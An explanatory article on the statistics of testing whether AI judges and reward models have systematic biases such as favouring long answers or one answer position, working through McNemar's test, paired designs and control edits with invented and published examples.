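# Testing whether a machine-learned judge has a systematic weakness: significance, effect size and the strength of the claim

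## Machine judges, systematic weaknesses and the logic of a statistical test

A machine-learned judge is a trained model that scores, ranks or classifies the outputs of other systems in place of a human assessor. Developers of language models use such judges in training, where another model learns from the judge's scores, and in evaluation, where the judge grades more answers than people have time to read. Errors in the judge therefore affect both the models trained on its scores and the results of evaluations. If a judge tends to favour long answers, a model trained on its scores will tend to become wordy, and a ranking based on its verdicts will place wordy models too high. Statistical tests help to establish whether a judge has such a tendency or whether a handful of bad verdicts only makes it look that way.

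### What a judge puts out

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for a response that it rates as better. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train the reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared, then adjust a language model so that its responses earn high scores on average. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by where the score comes from. In a discriminative model, a language model has an extra layer that outputs the score. A generative model uses the probability that a language model assigns to a preference label, such as "the first response is better". Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, so the score is implicit in the trained model. In all of these, a single score means little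 without another to compare it with. A simple formula converts the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt into a degree of confidence that one response is better.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge when instructed to. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, describe two established methods, in which the model either scores a single answer against stated criteria or compares two answers and picks the better one. They mostly use pairwise comparison because, they argue, context easily sways a score when the judge has no reference answer.

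A classifier assigns each item to a category, for example harmful or harmless, relevant or irrelevant. These kinds of judge overlap, since one language model can produce scores, pairwise verdicts or category labels depending on its instructions. For a statistical test, the form of the output matters more than how the judge produces it, because a score can shift slightly, whereas a verdict or label either changes or stays the same.

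### Accuracy, single errors and systematic weakness

People ask at least three questions about a judge's errors: how accurate it is overall, whether it went wrong on particular items, and whether it errs systematically under some condition. They can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews papers that introduce benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, screened 2,189 candidate papers, and human reviewers then read the remaining 522. To check the screening, the researchers drew 50 of the candidates at random and sorted them by hand. The model's decision matched theirs on 47, an accuracy of 94% on the sample. It kept two papers that it should have excluded and dropped one that it should have kept, and anyone can look up these three errors.

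Neither fact shows whether the classifier tends to drop papers of a certain type. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may have introduced undetected systematic errors, and that changes in wording over the years may have reduced the number of older papers in the review. Their sample was very unlikely to reveal a problem with the oldest papers, because only 14 of the 2,189 candidates dated from 2018 and 2019. A random sample of 50 would contain, on average, about 0.3 of these papers.

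A judge has a systematic weakness if it tends to err in one direction under a certain condition, across the whole population of relevant items it might be given. An auditor can test only a sample of that population, so a claim that a judge has such a weakness is also a claim about untested items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists several weaknesses that earlier studies attribute to language-model judges: favouring longer or more confident responses, responses in a particular position, and the judge's own outputs.

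For that reason, Zang and colleagues object to the usual practice of reporting a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set. A model may do well on clean data but poorly when the user makes typing errors or the response is in another language. Measuring the average drop under such a condition is an improvement, but the average describes only the sample. It does not show whether the drop came from the condition or from the chance selection of items.

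Overall accuracy can raise the same difficulty. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy carry more uncertainty because they have to account for chance in which questions were selected. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Whether an accuracy figure is a description or an inference depends on which kind of accuracy its author means, but a claim that a judge has a systematic weakness is always an inference.

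### An invented example: 400 pairs of answers

Suppose an auditor has 400 questions, each with two answers, and knows which answer is better. A pairwise judge picks the better answer in 320 pairs (80%). The auditor then lengthens the worse answer in every pair without adding content, changes nothing else, and runs the judge again. This time the judge picks the better answer in 296 pairs (74%).

Ye and colleagues ran real experiments of this kind. They took 500 questions from mathematics and science datasets and had one language model write a fairly good answer and a weaker one for each. Another model then lengthened an answer, with instructions not to go beyond the scope of the original. In one example, a terse calculation of the dot product of two vectors becomes a rambling, chatty one with the same result, 11.

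The two totals in the invented example, 320 and 296, conceal how individual verdicts moved. Of the 400 verdicts, 44 went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right:

| | Right after lengthening | Wrong after lengthening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before lengthening** | 276 | 44 | 320 |
| **Wrong before lengthening** | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| **Total** | 296 | 104 | 400 |

So 336 verdicts stayed the same and 64 flipped. The 44 flips from right to wrong are consistent with a judge that favours length. The other 20, from wrong to right, are the opposite of what that preference would produce. Perhaps the padding counted against the answer in some of those pairs. Some verdicts may also have changed for reasons unrelated to length, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Ye and colleagues allow for this by giving the judge the unaltered prompt a second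 time and recording how often its verdict stays the same.

Their main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. Here it would be 336 out of 400, or 84%. The analysis also has to account for the direction of the flips, because the rate would still be 84% if 32 verdicts had flipped each way. In that case the judge would still be right on 320 pairs, and there would be no evidence of a preference for length.

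The table shows that on these 400 pairs, in this run, the judge got 24 fewer verdicts right after the lengthening than before. It does not yet prove that the judge has a weakness for long answers, since another 400 pairs might have produced 31 flips in one direction and 33 in the other.

### The vocabulary of a test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually the assumption that the condition has no systematic effect on the judge. In the example, the null hypothesis is that flips from right to wrong are as common as flips from wrong to right across the population of such pairs. Each of the 64 flips would then be like a fair coin toss, and a split near 32 to 32 would be unsurprising, but the auditor found a split of 44 to 20.

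The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. In the example, it is the chance that 64 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 44 to 20. This calculation is called McNemar's test. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if the sceptic were right.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes everything else that went into the analysis as well as the null hypothesis, and a small p-value does not show which assumption is false. In the example, the auditor assumes, among other things, that the 400 pairs are a fair sample of the population and that the padding did not accidentally improve the worse answers. The calculation also assumes that the auditor did not choose which result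 to report by its p-value. Someone who tried ten styles of padding and reported only the one with the smallest p-value could easily get a small p-value even if length had no effect on the judge's verdicts.

Researchers commonly declare a result statistically significant when the p-value falls at or below a threshold, the significance level, which is usually 0.05. They are supposed to fix the threshold before they see the data. Two kinds of error are then possible:

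- A type I error is a false alarm: the auditor reports a weakness that the judge does not have. When the null hypothesis and the other assumptions are true, a threshold of 0.05 limits such errors to 5% of tests in the long run.
- A type II error is a miss: the judge has the weakness and the test fails to detect it. Power is the probability of avoiding a miss, and it always refers to an effect of a given size. A test may have high power against a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy and very little against a loss of one.

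How much harm these errors do depends on how the judge is used, which the customary significance threshold of 0.05 does not take into account. After a false alarm, a developer may retrain or discard a sound judge. After a miss, the judge stays in use, and if it is a reward model, its weakness continues to affect the model trained with it.

Power also explains why two competent audits of the same judge can seem to disagree. Suppose the weakness is real and each audit has 80% power to detect it. Greenland and colleagues calculate that both audits will reach significance only 64% of the time, and that exactly one will do so in 32% of cases.

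Effect size measures how much the condition changes the judge's behaviour. In the example, the simplest measure is the loss of six percentage points in accuracy. A p-value cannot replace it, because the p-value also depends on the precision of the study. Greenland and colleagues illustrate this with two trials that both observe a difference of 3 between two groups. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, is 2 in the first trial and 1 in the second, which gives p-values of 0.13 and 0.003 respectively. An auditor with enough pairs could therefore obtain a significant result for a loss of accuracy too small for any user to care about, while an auditor with too few could miss a serious weakness.

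A confidence interval shows both the estimated size of an effect and its uncertainty. Besides the null hypothesis, the auditor can test the hypothesis that lengthening lowers the judge's accuracy by two points, or five, or ten. The effect sizes for which the p-value stays above 0.05 make up the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, provided that the other assumptions hold. An interval from just above zero to ten points and an interval from five to seven points would both exclude "no effect", but a developer might reasonably act on the second and ask for more data after the first. The 95% describes the procedure over many valid studies, 95% of which would produce an interval containing the true effect, whereas any single interval either contains it or does not.

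### The common misreading of a p-value

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In an audit, p = 0.01 therefore does not mean that there is a 1% chance that the judge is sound. Many people misread p-values this way, and Greenland and colleagues put this error first in their list of 25 misinterpretations. The American Statistical Association also rejected this reading in the six principles it issued in 2016 (Retraction Watch, 2016).

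The chance that a significant result is wrong depends on how common the weakness is among the judges tested, which a p-value does not measure. Suppose auditors test 1,000 judges for a preference for longer answers, with a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power. If 100 of the judges have the weakness, the tests will on average detect 80 of them and raise 45 false alarms among the other 900, so 36% of the 125 significant results are false. If 500 have it, the same tests will on average give 400 correct detections and 25 false alarms, and the false share drops to about 6%.

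Training in statistics gives only limited protection against misinterpreting significant results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret such results, with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 80% of methodology instructors accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant result. In another, participants answered two questions, whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability. Only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists answered both correctly, as did 10.7% of the medical doctoral students. The studies differ a good deal in their questions and participants, and Lytsy and colleagues found some of the questionnaires unclear or mistaken, so the individual percentages deserve less weight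 than the consistent pattern.

### How often AI evaluations use statistics

Most published AI evaluations report no p-value. Arawjo, whose paper introduces evalstats, a software package for analysing evaluation results, writes that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from Bean and colleagues, whose finding is somewhat narrower. Among 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they found that 16.0%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The others may well report averages, but they don't show how much those averages might vary by chance.

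The figure is itself somewhat uncertain. Where two reviewers coded the same papers independently, they agreed on about 68% of the answers on average, which Bean and colleagues call moderate consistency. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not audits of judges. It is still relevant to judges, since 17.1% of the papers used a language model as a judge for at least part of their scoring.

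Adding a statistical test to the remaining papers would not be enough to support claims about a wider population. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling for any of their test items, while 12.3% relied entirely on conveniently available datasets. The usual p-value is calculated as if the items were a random sample from the population, and there is little reason to believe this of items chosen for convenience.

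## Designing the comparison that would reveal the weakness

The suspicion that a judge favours long answers is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify the judge, the questions, how much longer the answers are or what counts as favouring them. The result can depend on each of these. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first, which won most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on machine-written summaries and found a strong preference for the second position. In the 300 comparisons where the model chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second position 273 times. Both results may be right, because the two studies gave the model different material, but neither supports a general claim about which position GPT-4o-mini favours.

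### What the claim has to specify

A testable claim has six parts. In the invented audit of 400 pairs, the auditor might fill them in like this:

| Part | Choice in the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Judge | One dated version of the model, with a fixed prompt and fixed settings |
| Population | Pairs of answers to the kind of question the judge will grade in use, where the auditor knows which answer is better |
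| Condition | Padding that roughly doubles the length of the worse answer and adds no content |
| Outcome | Whether the judge picks the better answer |
| Direction | The auditor suspects a fall in accuracy, but the test will also count a rise |
| Margin | Three percentage points |

The claim is that padding the worse answer in each pair to about twice its length lowers this judge's accuracy on those pairs by more than three percentage points. The tester must choose this margin based on how the judge will be used, not from the data. A developer who trains another model on the judge's verdicts may want a smaller margin than someone who uses them to rank a few very different models, because training can amplify a small preference.

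The comparison also needs to detect bias in either direction. Ye and colleagues found that some judges preferred longer answers while others disliked very wordy ones, so an auditor who tests only for a preference for length could miss a real weakness.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges, made a prediction specific enough to be proven wrong. It predicted that three named reasoning models would all have a position bias below 0.05, measured as the distance between 0.5 and the proportion of verdicts that go to the first answer. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. A looser prediction, that reasoning models have less position bias than small models, would have passed, since the stronger models generally had less bias.

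Before seeing any results, the auditor should also fix the number of pairs, the instructions for the edit, the number of runs, the treatment of ties and unreadable verdicts, and the rule for discarding failed edits. Without a fixed discard rule, the auditor can easily bias the result by accident. Suppose the auditor reviewed the 44 verdicts that went from right to wrong in the invented audit, decided that the padding had gone too far in 12 of them and dropped those pairs. The flips would then split 32 to 20 instead of 44 to 20, and chance could easily produce the smaller imbalance. A rule written in advance would apply to all 400 pairs, including those whose verdict did not change.

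Writing the instructions for an edit takes some trial and error. The auditor can refine them on pairs that are left out of the test, and can assess the edits by reading them, without looking at the judge's verdicts.

### Long and short answers as they occur

In the simplest design, the auditor collects existing answers without editing them, divides them into long and short, and compares the average scores. This observational design is open to confounding because long answers differ from short ones in other ways that also affect the score. If long answers tend to be better, a judge that responds only to quality will give them higher scores.

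Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *RATE*, using a case where they have good reason to know the right answer. They treated the output of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative as a reward. The classifier is very accurate, so the length of a review should have almost no effect on its score. They assembled eleven datasets of roughly 9,000 reviews each, always with equal numbers of long and short reviews and of positive and negative ones. In the first dataset, half of the positive reviews were long. The share rose gradually until, in the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The gap in average score between long and short reviews became large, although the classifier had not changed, because by the last dataset comparing long reviews with short ones meant comparing positive reviews with negative ones.

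A larger sample reduces the role of chance but does not remove confounding. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), for example, reports a mild preference for length because the longer response wins 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess over 50% in so many comparisons. But the judges may have no preference for length if the longer responses were slightly better, or a stronger preference than the figure suggests if they were slightly worse. *Reliability without Validity* measures the preference for length by the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which has the same problem.

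An auditor can try to adjust for quality, for instance by comparing only answers that people rated equally, but this removes only the differences in quality that the ratings capture. Observational comparisons are still worth making because they take little effort, use real answers and can suggest which weaknesses deserve a proper test.

A paired design avoids this confounding. The judge sees each item with and without the condition, so the quality of the original item is the same on both sides of the comparison. The difficulty is then to design a perturbation that changes only the suspected feature.

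### Swapping the order of the answers

An auditor can test for position bias with a nearly perfect perturbation, showing the judge the same two answers again in the opposite order. The answers themselves don't change, so a difference in quality cannot explain a change of preference. A judge that ignores order should pick the same answer both times.

Many judges give inconsistent verdicts when the order of the two responses is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tried the swap on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared responses that contained advertising, the average rate of inconsistent verdicts was 31.4%.

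An inconsistency rate reflects both a preference for one position and instability. A judge that ignored order and picked either answer with equal probability would be inconsistent on half of the pairs, or on two thirds if a tie were a third equally likely verdict. Instability alone could therefore account for inconsistency rates of 25.3% or 44.4%, but not 76.2%.

To tell the two apart, the auditor has to look at the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. *BayesJudge* does this for three judges:

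| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times | Other inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude-Haiku-4.5 clearly favors the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gives far fewer inconsistent verdicts and has a weaker position bias, which *BayesJudge* treats as negligible.

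The measure in *Reliability without Validity* also depends on the direction of flips, because flips towards the first position offset flips towards the second. It is the distance of the first position's share of wins from one half. Each answer appears once in each position, so differences in quality do not affect that share. The scores range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, whose favoured position won about 69% of the time, though the measure does not record which position that was.

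Even this clean perturbation gives results that depend on which answer pairs are tested. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, so a test set full of near-ties will produce a higher rate of position bias than one in which the better answer is obvious.

The order of the answers also matters when the auditor is testing for a different weakness, such as a preference for padding. If the padded answer always came second, a judge like Claude-Haiku-4.5 might already choose it in most close cases because of its position, so padding could change few of the judge's choices. The auditor can either show every pair in both orders or assign the order at random.

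### Rewrites change more than length

Length is harder to manipulate than order because someone has to write the longer version. A language model usually does this, and it rarely changes length alone. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten a film review, it also removed stray formatting code. Whether lengthening or shortening, it tended to tidy the layout and make the tone slightly more formal. If the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until they added an instruction not to. When asked to change the tone of a neutral question about folding clothes, it turned "always the same size" into "annoyingly the same size". After edits like these, a change in score may have nothing to do with the feature the edit was meant to change.

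Automatic checks can remove the worst edits. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on superficial features, discards an edited response if it is identical to the original or shares too few words with it. For mathematics, code and similar material, it also discards any edit that loses a number. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two language models to rate rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well they make the intended change and preserve the rest. But a rewriter that slightly polishes every response would pass most such checks, and a judge might reward the polish rather than the intended change.

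### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting each response a second time. To measure the effect of length on a reward model, their method, RATE, works as follows:

1. Label each response as long or short.
2. Have a language model rewrite the long responses as short ones and the short responses as long ones, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite each result back to its original length category.
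4. Score the two rewrites and take the long version's score minus the short version's. The score of the original response plays no part.

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so both have its tidy layout and formal tone. On average, those changes should affect both scores equally, so subtracting one score from the other should cancel their effect.

In symbols, let R(y) be the score of response y, and let Re(y, long) and Re(y, short) be its rewrites. The estimated effect of length on one response is:

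- for a response that was originally long: R(Re(Re(y, short), long)) − R(Re(y, short))
- for a response that was originally short: R(Re(y, long)) − R(Re(Re(y, long), short))

The average over the originally long responses estimates the effect of length on those responses (the average treatment effect on the treated). The average over the originally short responses estimates the effect that length would have on them (the effect on the untreated). Averaging the two, weighted by the number of responses in each group, gives the overall average treatment effect. These effects can differ considerably, and an auditor who fears that a model will learn to pad short answers needs the effect on the untreated.

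One of the published samples shows the cancellation. The feature being tested is whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its quality. The original begins with "Imagine" and contains several typing errors, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores it 0.064. The first rewrite begins with "Picture" but also corrects the errors, and scores 0.096. The second rewrite goes back to "Imagine", keeps the corrections and scores 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 0.032, but comparing the two rewrites gives a reduction of only 0.001.

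RATE also did well in the experiment with the film-review classifier. As positive reviews became longer, the simple comparison of averages gave a growing estimate of the effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. In a second experiment, Reber and colleagues used 5,148 responses that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity, and varied how often helpful responses were also complex, from no association to a perfect one. As the association grew stronger, the simple comparison's estimate of the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores rose, while RATE's stayed nearly constant.

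They then applied RATE to reward models that developers use. The simple comparison overstated FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM's preference for length. A second model, designed to remove several of FsfairX's biases, no longer favoured length but had begun to penalise complexity. Both rounds of rewriting for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

The evidence for the second rewrite is weaker than the evidence against simple comparisons. In the helpfulness experiment, estimates from a single rewrite also stayed nearly constant. On a set of explanatory answers, single and double rewriting gave very different estimates of the effect of length, but nobody knows the true effect, so the disagreement alone does not show which estimate is better. The argument for rewriting twice depends mainly on the reasoning about cancellation and on samples like the film review.

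That reasoning assumes that accidental changes add to or subtract from the score independently of the feature under study, and that they follow the same pattern in both rewrites. The first rewrite also has to preserve the content, and in another of the published samples it does not. A helpful summary of treatments for anxiety scores 0.164, and the deliberately unhelpful rewrite, "There are pills and talking", scores 0.047. When the rewriter tries to make this helpful again, it has too little to work with and asks for more details, which scores 0.040. RATE's estimate for this response is therefore slightly negative, although making the response unhelpful cut its score by 0.117.

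Part of the cause, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge, is that their rewriter does not see the original prompt. Shortening a long answer could lose content in the same way. For an audit of padding, starting with short answers is probably safer, because the rewriter can delete padding more reliably than it can restore missing facts.

### Comparing a targeted edit with harmless ones

The auditor can also measure side effects by making harmless edits of a similar size and checking whether the targeted edit flips more verdicts than they do. This control is necessary because almost any edit can flip a verdict. *perturber* (2026) gives examples in which a doubled space or a typing error turns a model's correct answer to a science question into a wrong one. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such flips happen.

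Comparing each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the unedited item does not solve this problem. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses that baseline for judges that decide whether a passage is biased. This removes each judge's standing preferences, such as a lean towards one verdict, and the study sensibly tests whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other. The study also claims that the baseline removes the judge's inconsistency on clean text. That is true only if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input. Otherwise some verdicts will flip without any edit.

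*Compared to What?* (2026) likens choosing a harmless edit to choosing a control condition in an experiment, and suggests using a paraphrase as a kind of placebo. The experimenter first measures what share of the text the targeted edit changes. A language model then paraphrases the original, changing a similar share of the text while keeping its meaning. In the invented audit, a suitable placebo would be the worse answer, reworded but kept at its original length.

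In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) test eleven language models on decisions about people and cases, using two controls. They wrote 3,000 short case descriptions from ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice, and gave most of the models 300 of them. Each case has a second version that differs in a supposedly irrelevant detail. For example, "James Smith" becomes "Jamal Washington", a top analyst's recommendation becomes one from an investor's blog, or a 95% survival rate becomes a 5% death rate. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes.

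Basu and Chakraborty's first control is a null set of 300 pairs that differ only in punctuation or by one synonym. About 5% of decisions flipped, so they test whether a targeted swap flips more than 5% of decisions, rather than more than zero. The second control makes 20 random word substitutions in each case, of the same length as the targeted swap and in the same part of the text. A case counts as a win if the targeted swap flips the decision and at least one random substitution does not. They treat a win rate above 55% as confirmation that the model is responding to the detail and not merely to a change in the text.

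The 5% baseline is right in principle, since harmless edits flip some decisions. But 5% of 300 is only 15 flips, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. Using a single baseline for eleven models is harder to defend. Three of them flipped on only 1.1% to 1.3% of the *targeted* swaps, so a noise rate of 5% is almost certainly too high for them. A swap that flipped 4% of their decisions would count as noise even if harmless edits flipped almost none. For a less stable model, 5% may be too low, and noise could count as a real effect. Each model needs its own baseline, preferably a separate one for each field.

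The same baseline gives Basu and Chakraborty doubtful grounds for concluding that safeguards against demographic bias broadly work. They point out that no field had a flip rate above 4.7% for names and other demographic details, but the confidence interval for that figure extends to 10.5%. The flip rate also ignores direction, so it does not show whether the changed decisions tended to favour James or Jamal.

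The paper gives no justification for its 55% cut-off, and its definition of the win rate makes the cut-off almost impossible to reach. A case counts as a win only if the targeted swap flips the decision, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. If changing the name flipped 20 decisions out of 100 and the random substitutions flipped none, that would be strong evidence that the name matters, but the win rate would be only 20%. The highest flip rate for any field and type of swap, pooled across the models, was 22.6%, so no pooled result could have reached the cut-off.

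The 20 substitutions would support a better test. If the targeted swap has no special effect, it is interchangeable with the 20 random ones. The auditor can therefore pick one of the 21 edits at random for every case, count the flips, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with at least as many flips as the targeted swaps produced. This works only if the random substitutions are a fair control. Replacing a random word can garble a sentence, and such edits may flip more decisions than harmless ones would, which could hide a real weakness.

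The targeted details may also not all be irrelevant. The 22.6% came from investment decisions in which the source of a recommendation changed, and an investor might reasonably trust a leading analyst more than a blog. People have to judge whether such a detail is relevant, because no control edit can settle that.

### Edits for twelve suspected biases

Ye and colleagues built the padding experiment described earlier as part of a larger set, which covers twelve suspected biases and six judges:

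| Suspected bias | What differs between the presentations | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers | 439 |
| Verbosity | The length of the worse answer | 500 |
| Compassion fade | Whether the judge sees the names of the models that wrote the answers | 439 |
| Bandwagon | A statement that 60% to 90% of people prefer one answer | 150 |
| Distraction | An irrelevant remark, such as that one assistant loves pasta | 439 |
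| Fallacy oversight | The reasoning in the better answer, which becomes chaotic | 500 |
| Authority | An invented quotation, book reference or web address | 150 |
| Sentiment | The tone of an answer: cheerful, sad, angry or fearful | 500 |
| Diversity | A statement of the author's identity, such as "refugee" | 150 |
| Chain of thought | An instruction to solve the problem step by step first | 439 |
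| Self-enhancement | Who scores a model's answer: the model itself or other models | 150 |
| Refinement awareness | Whether the judge sees the earlier draft of an improved answer | 500 |

They report the robustness rate for the first nine, the change in accuracy for chain of thought, and the relative change in an average score for the last two.

Not all of these comparisons isolate the bias in question. The measure of self-enhancement compares the score a model gives its own answer with the scores other models give that answer. ChatGPT gave its own answers 5.21 on average, while the other models gave them 6.25. This could mean that ChatGPT underrates its own answers in particular or that it grades all answers strictly. To tell which, we would also need to know how strictly it scores other models' answers.

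The fallacy-oversight edit is supposed to make the better answer worse, so a good judge should change its verdict, and Ye and colleagues describe a changed verdict as correct. But the robustness rate counts an *unchanged* verdict as a success, which makes the reported rates of 0.917 to 0.985 hard to interpret.

The edits to tone show why it matters which answer the auditor changes. GPT-4o kept its original verdict in only 24.3% of pairs when the better answer was made angry, but in 98.7% when the worse answer was. A bias against anger would produce this pattern, because making an answer less attractive to the judge cannot change a verdict that already went against it. Padding the worse answer readily reveals a bias toward length, but in the invented audit a bias against padding could likewise show up only in the 80 pairs where the judge had originally picked the worse answer. A fuller design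 would also pad the better answer in a separate run.

Ye and colleagues had five people check samples of the edits. All of the lengthened answers were longer as intended, but the majority judged only 92.8% of them free of unintended bias, leaving 7.2% that may be flawed. GPT-4o changed its verdict on just 2.3% of the pairs with a lengthened answer, so flawed edits could conceivably account for every change.

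The control run, which gives the judge the unaltered prompt again, measures how often its verdicts change anyway. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when the prompt included the names of the models behind the answers, and 85.6% when nothing changed, so there is no sign that the names had any effect. Without the control run, the 14.2% of verdicts that changed might have been attributed to the names.

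The paper describes several of the biases as significant but reports no p-values or confidence intervals. This hardly matters for the largest effects. ChatGPT kept 56.6% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed, compared with 90.6% when nothing changed. GPT-4-Turbo kept 81.8% and 85.6%, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. If the two rates came from separate samples of 439 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

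## Choosing and computing the test

The standard error of 2.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo was calculated as if the judge's two rates came from separate sets of pairs, but both came from the same pairs. A reader can't do much better with only the published totals, but an auditor who keeps the verdict on every item can compare each item with itself, which usually detects smaller effects. The right test depends on the judge's output. McNemar's test suits right-or-wrong verdicts, but for numerical scores the auditor has to choose among several tests, which can give different results.

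### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong verdicts

In the invented audit, the padding flipped 44 verdicts from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, leaving the judge with 24 fewer right verdicts. Verdicts that stayed the same don't affect this difference, so testing whether accuracy changed is the same as testing whether the two kinds of flip are equally common.

Let L (losses) be the number of flips from right to wrong and G (gains) the number from wrong to right. Under the null hypothesis, L behaves like the number of heads in L + G tosses of a fair coin. For 64 tosses the expected number is 32, with a standard deviation of √64 / 2 = 4. The observed 44 is three standard deviations above that. In general:

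z = (L − G) / √(L + G)

McNemar's statistic is the square of z:

(L − G)² / (L + G) = 24² / 64 = 9.0

With enough flips, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The probability of a value of 9.0 or more is about 0.003.

The approximation uses a smooth curve for a count that can only move in whole steps. A continuity correction allows for this by subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 23² / 64 = 8.3 and a p-value of about 0.004. The auditor can also skip the approximation and add up the coin-toss probabilities directly:

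p = 2 × [P(44 heads) + P(45 heads) + … + P(64 heads)] = 0.0037

The factor of 2 is there because a split of 20 to 44 would have been equally surprising.

This exact binomial version is somewhat too cautious, because the possible p-values also move in steps and its false-alarm rate usually ends up below the chosen threshold. The mid-p version compensates by counting only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the error rates and power of these versions and preferred both the mid-p and the uncorrected test to the exact one. With 64 flips the choice hardly matters, but with 8 flips it can decide whether the result is significant:

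| Version | p-value for 44 losses, 20 gains | p-value for 7 losses, 1 gain |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0027 | 0.034 |
| Continuity correction | 0.0040 | 0.077 |
| Exact binomial | 0.0037 | 0.070 |
| Mid-p | 0.0026 | 0.039 |

The auditor should therefore choose the version in advance. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares classifiers that assign subject headings to papers, switches to the mid-p version when there are fewer than 20 flips. The number of flips matters here rather than the number of items, because an audit of 10,000 pairs that produces 8 flips still has very little data about direction.

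Many judges can also declare a tie, so the auditor has to decide what counts as right. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used McNemar's test with the continuity correction to compare ways of reducing bias, on 400 pairs with human verdicts. Soumik counted a tie as right only if the human verdict was also a tie. One of the methods shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie when the two verdicts conflict, so its measured accuracy depends partly on this scoring rule. An auditor who gives half a point for a tie has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and needs one of the tests for numerical scores.

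### What the auditor loses by ignoring the pairs

Someone who overlooked the pairing might compare 320 out of 400 with 296 out of 400 as if they came from different questions. The standard test for two independent proportions gives z = 2.02 and a p-value of about 0.04. With a continuity correction, the p-value is 0.053, which is not significant at 0.05.

Both analyses estimate a loss of six percentage points, but the standard error is 3.0 points for separate samples and 2.0 for paired ones. With separate samples, one set of questions might happen to be harder than the other, which adds to the standard error. The audit uses the same questions on both sides, and a judge that gets a pair right without padding usually gets it right with padding too (the correlation between the two verdicts is about 0.56). To get the standard error down to 2.0 points with separate samples, the auditor would need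 nearly 900 questions on each side.

The unpaired test also can't distinguish between very different patterns of flips that happen to have the same totals:

| Losses | Gains | Unpaired p-value | McNemar p-value (no correction for the last two, exact for the first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0000001 |
| 44 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 104 | 80 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

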